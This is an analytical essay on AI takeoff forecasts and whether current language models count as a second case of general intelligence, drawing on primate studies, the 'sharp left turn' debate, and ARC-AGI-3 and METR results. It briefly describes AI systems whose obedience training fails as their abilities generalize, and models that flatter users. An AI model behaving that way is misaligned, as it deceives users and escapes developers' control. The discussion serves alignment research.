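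One of his examples is the expedition that Robert Burke and William Wills led across Australia in 1860 and 1861. Short of food on the way back, they ate nardoo, a fern that local people lived on. The local people used an elaborate method to make it safe, but the explorers skipped most of the steps and grew steadily weaker, even though they ate large amounts. Both died in a place where people with brains no larger than theirs had lived for thousands of years.

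In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested the related idea that humans are born especially good at learning from others. They gave the same tests to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tasks tested understanding of the physical world, including space, quantities and causes. In one, the participant had to follow a reward hidden under one of several moving cups. Other tasks were social and required copying a solution, communicating and understanding what someone else intended.

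Children and chimpanzees both got about 68% of the physical trials right, and orangutans about 59%. On the social tasks, the children scored about 74%, while the apes scored only 33% to 36%. In one task, a person showed how to open a plastic tube with a treat inside. The children copied the method, but the apes generally tried to break the tube or pull the treat out with their teeth.

Frans de Waal and three other primatologists objected that the conditions were unequal. The children had a tester of their own species and a parent nearby, while the apes had a human tester and sat behind a barrier. Herrmann and colleagues replied that the chimpanzees had done as well as the children on the physical tasks, which a human also gave. That answers the worry that the apes were frightened or uninterested, but the social tasks depend far more on reading a human's gestures.

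David Leavens, Kim Bard and William Hopkins also objected that the apes and the children were raised differently. By age two and a half, a child has had thousands of hours of people pointing at things and naming them. Apes raised closely with humans do better on social tasks than apes raised in institutions. The children's social skills may therefore come partly from culture, and not only from the inherited ability that makes culture possible. The toddlers and chimpanzees scored equally on physical problems, but many of the chimpanzees were older than the toddlers, and adult humans may still reason better about such problems.

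Ngo mentions a result by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland that explains how a small improvement in copying could produce a sudden gain. Suppose that each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*. The average number of successful copies before the skill is lost is

p / (1 − p).

If each attempt to copy a skill succeeds 90% of the time, the skill is copied an average of 9 times before an attempt fails. At 95% the average is 19, and at 99% it is 99. Better memory or attention could therefore improve copying gradually while the lifetime of a skill rises steeply, and a skill that lasts longer is more likely to be improved by someone.

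If Henrich is right, much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees is a poor guide to how much a better algorithm would improve a machine, because language models start with accumulated human knowledge. But culture may not explain the whole gap. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* points out that humans have evolved alongside culture for about ten thousand generations. Children's ability to learn from adults may therefore be a result of culture rather than its original cause.

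### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares used the human case to argue that AI systems will at some point start to work well in domains far from their training, a change he called a "sharp left turn". He expects a sufficiently general AI to master physics or bioengineering, probably without explicit training for its greatest feats, much as humans reached the Moon without evolving for spaceflight. An AI could do this without rewriting itself, since humans got far ahead of other animals without being able to redesign their brains.

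Soares's main concern is alignment, or getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people invented contraception once they could reason about reproduction. Soares expects AI systems' abilities to extend to new situations while the training meant to keep them obedient fails. He calls humans "the one real example of intelligence being developed", and points out that they quickly exceeded other animals on simple measures such as airspeed, altitude and weight carried.

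Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, had already argued in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) that evolution is a poor model of how people will build AGI. Byrnes distinguishes an outer process that searches for a design from the inner algorithm that it finds. In the evolutionary analogy, the outer process does nearly all the design work, as natural selection did for the brain, and the inner algorithm is the intelligent mind. Byrnes instead expects engineers to write the learning algorithm themselves. Learning algorithms rest on fairly simple principles, so people can design them. They also take a lot of computation to run, and an automated search would have to run a huge number of trials. By contrast, an algorithm that recognises a truck in a photograph takes little computation to run but is far too complicated to program by hand.

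Byrnes preferred to compare the genome to the program that engineers write, and a person's childhood to training. On this comparison, the change from chimpanzees to humans is like replacing one learning algorithm with a better one, which can still bring a sudden gain. He thought the transformer was an advance on earlier methods and expected better algorithms to follow.

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Quintin Pope, 2023) argues that humans pulled ahead of other animals when they found a way to pass on more of what they learned. An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly everything it has learned disappears when it dies, and only a slight change in the population's genes remains. Pope assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation. Even if only one part in 10,000 of this learning survived as culture, knowledge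 would grow roughly 100,000 times as fast as natural selection could add it.

The figure of 100,000 depends on treating one update in a brain as equal to one generation of natural selection, which nobody can justify precisely. But Pope's main point does not need the number. Developers spend most of their computing on one large model and keep what it learns, rather than training billions of small models, deleting them and keeping only a slight change to the design.

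Developers often train new models from scratch, but Pope notes that each leading model uses several times as much computing as the last. If each used four times as much, all the earlier models together would have used a third as much as the newest one (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on). Even if developers could reuse all of that earlier computing perfectly, they would gain far less than humans gained from culture.

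Pope still considers a fast takeoff possible by other means. AI systems could do AI research, or run rapid experiments to gather their own training data. He expects these to produce a smaller jump than culture did, and to give developers more chance to experiment and correct mistakes.

In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes (2025) replied that Pope had explained only part of human progress. Science requires people to generate ideas and pass them on, select the good ones, and build on those indefinitely. Language models already absorb enormous quantities of ideas, but in early 2025 Byrnes thought public models could not yet select among ideas to permanently improve what they knew. Mathematicians locked in a building with pencils and paper will know more mathematics after a month, without any new data. AI systems that could do this in every field might go far beyond human knowledge, and Byrnes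 saw no reason why the amount of data they collected would indicate how far they had gone.

Pope is right that the mechanism behind the human jump is mostly absent from AI training. That makes the history of apes weak evidence for a sharp left turn, but it is not evidence that progress will be smooth. An AI that could learn permanently from its work and share what it learned with millions of copies of itself would have an advantage over today's systems somewhat like the advantage humans have over chimpanzees.

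### Predictions and the record since 2023

| Forecaster | Prediction for successive AI systems | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Gradual gains in each field, with large economic effects before AI far surpasses humans | A sudden move from modest effects to overwhelming power |
| Yudkowsky | Uneven gains with limited effect on the economy, then a very fast rise past human level | Several years of explosive economic growth without such a rise |
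| Soares | A sudden spread of ability to domains far from training | Systems that pass major thresholds of ability without one |
| Pope | Gains that follow computing, data and better methods | A burst of generality without matching changes in training |

In 2021 Christiano also expected coding assistants to start out poor and improve in small steps until they greatly sped up programming, which describes the following years well. He and Yudkowsky later estimated the probability that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano gave about 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky's view by about two to one.

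When Christiano suggested measuring the rate of AI progress, Yudkowsky asked what the vertical axis of such a graph would even be. The Epoch Capabilities Index is one attempt at an answer. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks by assuming that a model's score on a benchmark is approximately

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the results at once. The table shows the index for four OpenAI models that were among the leaders when they came out.

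| Model | Date | Index | Points gained per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. In September 2026 Epoch AI put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year, though the exact values differ slightly between editions of the index. Progress therefore sped up once and has been fairly steady since.

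Steady progress on the index can still look sudden on a single test. If *a* is 0.2, a model 10 points below the benchmark's difficulty scores 12%, and one 10 points above it scores 88%. At 15 points a year, the leading models would go from the first score to the second in 16 months. Yudkowsky cites the Go program AlphaGo as a break in the trend, while Christiano would first compare the improvement with how much more DeepMind was spending than earlier teams. A jump on one task is therefore weak evidence for either view.

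The index from 2023 to 2026 fits the forecasts of Christiano and Pope better than it fits a sharp left turn. A change like the one from chimpanzees to humans would affect many domains at once, so it should have raised scores on many benchmarks together and produced a clear break in the index. The acceleration in 2024 was much smaller.

This is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky, whose most confident predictions concern what happens after AI passes a threshold. The index does not show where such a threshold might be, and it measures performance on tests that people have written, not the ability to make discoveries or improve an AI system. Its steady rise is a reasonable basis for forecasting the next model's test scores, but a much weaker one for predicting what will happen once AI systems do most of the research on their successors.

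## Whether current AI systems are a second case

Models can keep improving on tests while people still disagree about whether they have general intelligence. In 2023, Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* argued that the leading language models do, and compared them with ENIAC, a slow and awkward machine from 1945 that people now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Morris and colleagues were more cautious that year, putting language models at the "emerging" level of AGI and finding no released system at the next level, "competent", according to *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026).

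In *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?*, published in Nature in February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that it does. If they are right, humans are still the only natural case of general intelligence but no longer the only case.

### The argument from equal standards

Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They assume that humans qualify, setting aside LeCun's view that nobody does. People infer that another person understands something from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside that person's head, and Chen and colleagues want to hold machines to the same standard.

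In an article for the University of California, Johnson describes their three tiers of evidence:

- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- Expert level: gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues think the leading models have reached the first two tiers. They don't require the third, because hardly any human reaches it. A March 2025 study supports their claim about the first tier. Judges chatted with a person and a program at the same time and had to pick the person. They chose GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time. A perfect imitation would be chosen only 50% of the time, so the judges must have had some wrong ideas about how people write.

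People answer several objections to machine intelligence by pointing to a human with the same shortcoming. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a news site for philosophers, quotes several of these replies. The reply to models' lack of bodies is that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. The reply to their needing far more examples than children do is that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a single year.

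The chess example works if intelligence is a level of skill, but much less well if general intelligence is a capacity to learn, because someone who needed ten years for every new game would never learn many. The Hawking example is also incomplete, since he grew up seeing, hearing and moving like other children. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, pointed out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but then call it an anthropocentric bias to count the tasks that humans do with their bodies.

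They concede that language models don't form their own goals, but reply that the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent even if it only answered questions. Will Conner, another commenter, objected that general intelligence might require forming new goals in unfamiliar situations, and that the oracle analogy doesn't address this. He seems right that they needed to say more.

They answer the objection about false statements by saying that people also have false memories and assert them confidently. But people often know roughly where their knowledge ends. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models still gave confident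 verdicts.

This weakness has shrunk but not disappeared. A test by the firm Artificial Analysis, scored from −100 to 100, penalises a wrong answer more than an admission of ignorance. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best score in autumn 2026, at 54, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

### Whether it matters how a model works

Some critics reject the rule of equal standards itself. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) objects to treating minds and models as comparable black boxes. He argues that intelligence is the best available explanation of what people do because nobody fully understands how a brain produces thought. But engineers built language models and know that they work by statistical prediction of the next token, which he thinks is enough to explain their behaviour without adding intelligence. In his view,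 establishing AGI would require showing that a system does something its known mechanism can't explain.

The mechanism is probably not known in the sense he needs. Engineers know the training objective, which is to predict text (and, in later stages, to solve problems), but they can't say in any detail which internal procedures the training produced. Similarly, biologists know that natural selection favours reproduction, but that doesn't explain how anyone proves a theorem. Bergen, one of the four, told Johnson that researchers do not understand why they succeeded. Vannacci replies in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, a longer version in Italian, that complexity is different from mystery. That is true, but his test would still have the odd result that people would fail it if neuroscientists ever explained human behaviour completely.

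Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, made a better version of the objection in the comments on Daily Nous. A machine that looked up its answers in an enormous table, with a good reply to every possible conversation, would behave perfectly but have no intelligence, so intelligence can't consist of behaviour. Behaviour is only evidence of intelligence, and Maudlin says people should weigh it with everything else they know. Similarly, a shopper can identify fruit at a glance, but should look more carefully after learning that someone has been making convincing fakes.

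Maudlin is right about the definition, but behaviour is stronger evidence than the table suggests. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of 25 words, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No real machine can work by looking up whole conversations, so one that answers new questions well must have found regularities that carry over to them. Maudlin replies that language models show an unintelligent system can be much smaller than the table, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

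Whether current AI systems are a second case depends largely on whether one accepts functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on what a system does and how its states work together, whatever it is made of. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) identifies functionalism as the theory behind the Nature article. People who reject it may never accept a machine as a second case. They could still agree that a machine does law, mathematics and plumbing diagrams as well as people do, which is what most forecasts are about.

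### Learning unfamiliar games

Quattrociocchi and colleagues, in a shorter reply in Nature, argue mainly about how models are tested. The term AGI originally meant flexible competence in new situations, and they think Chen and colleagues have replaced this with high scores on benchmarks. Developers train models on material that closely resembles the benchmarks, so a high score may not carry over to situations that differ even slightly. This objection is much more serious than their point about productivity. They cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but that is poor evidence about generality, since a healthy ten-year-old has general intelligence and adds nothing to productivity.

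ARC-AGI-3 addresses it better than most tests. ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026. Each of its 135 environments is a turn-based game without instructions, so the player has to discover what the actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The test therefore covers some of what Conner thought was missing. People with no preparation solved every game.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring at launch. If the second-best of ten first-time human players needed *h* actions for a level and the AI needed *a*, the AI's score for that level was

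(h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.

An AI that took twice as many actions as the person would score 25%, and one that took ten times as many would score 1%. The table gives results under ARC Prize's standard conditions.

| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

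Much of the argument about these numbers concerns the harness, the software that passes the state of the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a large gain for GPT-5.6 Sol from keeping the model's reasoning between moves and summarising old material instead of cutting it off.

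The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted settings like these, provided that they are available to every customer and nobody developed them for the benchmark. He ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge about the test. Gains from such harnesses may not carry over to other games. With a hand-crafted harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game that the harness's designers knew and 0% on one they didn't know.

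ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra both with OpenAI's memory settings and on the standard harness. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.9% with the memory settings. With the model's reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7% with those settings, compared with 35.2% on the standard harness. Most of Astra's shortfall on the standard harness therefore seems to be due to memory.

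The lower figure is the right one for measuring progress, because GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% came from the same harness, a point that TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes against much of the news coverage, including its own. For a comparison with people, the higher figure seems fairer. Human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, and nobody would test them with that ability removed. With its memory settings and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of the levels. (The median is an easier standard than the second-best of ten.)

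However, the run that scored 99.9% cost about $18,800. Even if it had covered all 135 games, that would be about $140 a game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human players at most about $18.

The games may also have been more familiar to the later models than to people. Claude Opus 5 came out after the format was public, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes an independent check with a private set of puzzle games called Witness. Opus 5 improved far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In one Witness game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less common way, it did worse than the previous model. These results would be consistent with training on similar puzzles, though they don't prove that Anthropic did any. Astra also came out after the format was public, so the same doubt applies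 to it.

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. The games are small and predictable, and each has a definite end, unlike most of what people have to learn. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that at the end of October, OpenAI had published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional work. OpenAI defines AGI by economically valuable work, so it was still an open question whether Astra met that definition.

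### Longer tasks

METR's measurements are closer to ordinary work, although most of its tasks involve software. METR times skilled people on each task, gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve of roughly this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ H − log₂ t))).

Here *t* is the time a person needs to complete a task, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *H* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If β is 0.6 and *H* is 10 hours, the model will complete about 80% of two-hour tasks and about 20% of fifty-hour tasks. The hours measure how difficult a task is for people, and the model may finish it in minutes.

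METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the time horizon of GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and of GPT-5 at 214 minutes. In March, METR fixed a problem in its statistical model, and the fix lowered the figures for recent systems by up to 20%. In May, METR listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length, so a couple of lucky successes can change the estimate a lot.

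At least in software, these results count against Quattrociocchi and colleagues' claim that language models struggle with long tasks. We can infer less from them about jobs where nobody can specify success in advance, or where a newcomer has to pick up months of context from colleagues.

Whether all this makes the best systems a second case depends partly on wording. *Turing cycles* objects more to the question Chen and colleagues ask than to their argument. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that nobody can name the day computers began to play chess at human level, though that day had clearly passed by the time they could easily beat the world champion. The leading systems of late 2026 have a good deal of generality. The claim that they have reached human level is stronger, and their unreliable recall and the lack of evidence from open-ended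 work are reasons to doubt it.

### Why a second case would not be an independent one

Even if current AI systems do count as generally intelligent, they would not show that general intelligence is less rare than it seemed, for much the same reason that Neanderthals are not a separate case. The models exist only because people designed the networks, built the chips and wrote nearly all the training text. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in an October 2025 interview quoted in Willison (2025) that developers are building "ghosts or spirits", because they train models to imitate humans rather than through evolution.

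The likelihood ratio shows why this matters. To learn how often evolution produces intelligence, one would compare

P(language models exist | humans exist, evolution easy) / P(language models exist | humans exist, evolution hard).

Human engineers are about as likely to build AI systems if intelligence evolved on millions of planets as they are if it evolved only on Earth. These systems are therefore little evidence of how often evolution produces intelligence, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A radio signal from another planet would be much stronger evidence, because it would come from a second run of evolution.

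The one small exception is the version of the hypothesis in which human intelligence was hard to evolve because workable designs for minds are extremely rare. If they were, engineers should probably have had more trouble finding one, so their success counts slightly against that version. It has no bearing on whether the origin of life or of complex cells depended on luck.

Having several AI models doesn't give us several independent cases either. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each built a leading system, but all three use related networks, train on much the same text and hire from the same pool of researchers.

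We would learn much more from a second case about how hard the engineering is on a planet that already has humans. A second case would also confirm by observation the second premise of the existence proof, that engineers can reproduce in another medium what the brain does, which now rests on argument. And it would give an actual figure for the compute required, almost certainly far below the evolution anchor. That figure would leave out the work of producing the training text, which took billions of people several thousand years. It is still useful to engineers, who get the text almost free, but it doesn't measure what it would take to produce intelligence from nothing.

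With humans as the only example, nobody can tell which human traits general intelligence requires and which are incidental. Language models have no childhood, hunger or hands, so if they have general intelligence, a learner can do without these. But the models learned from text written by people with bodies, and that text contains much of what those people knew about pushing, falling and being hungry. General intelligence in these models therefore would not show that it could have arisen in a world where nothing had ever had a body.

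### Karpathy's space of minds

Although language models depend on human text, Karpathy argues in *The space of minds*, a November 2025 blog post, that they won't simply resemble people. He describes a large space of possible intelligences in which all animals, including humans, occupy a single point or a small cloud. He places language models elsewhere in that space because different pressures produced them.

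Natural selection shaped animals to keep a body alive in a dangerous world, which led to fear, anger and a drive for status. Animals that live in groups also had to deal with one another. A language model is shaped mostly by imitating text. Developers then reward it for solving particular kinds of problem, and companies choose among versions partly by which ones users like, which encourages flattery. Karpathy thinks the difference in pressures matters more than the difference between chips and brain tissue.

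He uses it to explain why the models' abilities are so uneven. An animal that fails badly at any one of the tasks it faces may die, so selection pushes animals towards being at least adequate at all of them. There is no similar pressure on a model that cannot count the letters in a word, and the fault may remain until a developer happens to work on it. This explanation is plausible, but it makes animals sound more general than they are, because a wasp was never selected for ability at tasks that wasps don't meet.

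If Karpathy is right, human tests can mislead when applied to machines. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without using research on human intelligence tests. Because of the common factor *g*, an examiner can learn a lot about a person from a few tests. Someone who wins a gold medal at a mathematics olympiad can also count letters. A system produced by a different process may have the hard abilities without the easy ones, so testers have to check both.

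AI also seems unlikely to move in a single line from narrow systems to human level and then to superintelligence. The philosopher Susan Schneider criticises the common assumption that it will. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses her category of "savant" AI, which is far above humans in some areas and far below them in others. A system could be superhuman at mathematics for years before it was as reliable as an average office worker.

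### Humans as a yardstick

Forecasters in 2026 mostly use humans to define what they are forecasting, not to estimate when it will arrive. Cotra's earlier biological anchors report based its date partly on estimates of the brain's computation. METR's time horizon uses human data only for its unit, the time a task takes a person.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, says that the horizon has been doubling roughly every four months and that, if this continues, AI systems could do tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks. Going from 16 hours to a working month of about 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings. Counting from March 2026, when METR tested Claude Mythos Preview, the horizon would reach a working month in spring 2027 at four months per doubling, or in early 2028 at the seven months that METR found for 2019 to 2025. This projection depends on the trend continuing and on a starting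 point that METR considers barely measurable, but not on how brains work or how long they took to evolve.

The Forecasting Research Institute set a much higher standard when it surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree that AGI exists before 2100, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. The standard is again human performance, but the date comes from the experts' judgement. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

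The two forecasts are about 23 years apart but don't necessarily contradict each other. A system could complete half of all month-long software tasks in 2027 and still be worse than a good lawyer, teacher or manager in 2040. Most of the gap probably comes from how much of human ability each forecast requires and how far each forecaster trusts a trend line.

Measuring how long people take to finish tasks is also getting harder. Timing three people on each of 50 month-long tasks would take METR more than twelve person-years of skilled work, and by the time the results came in, models might be able to do tasks that no person can finish.
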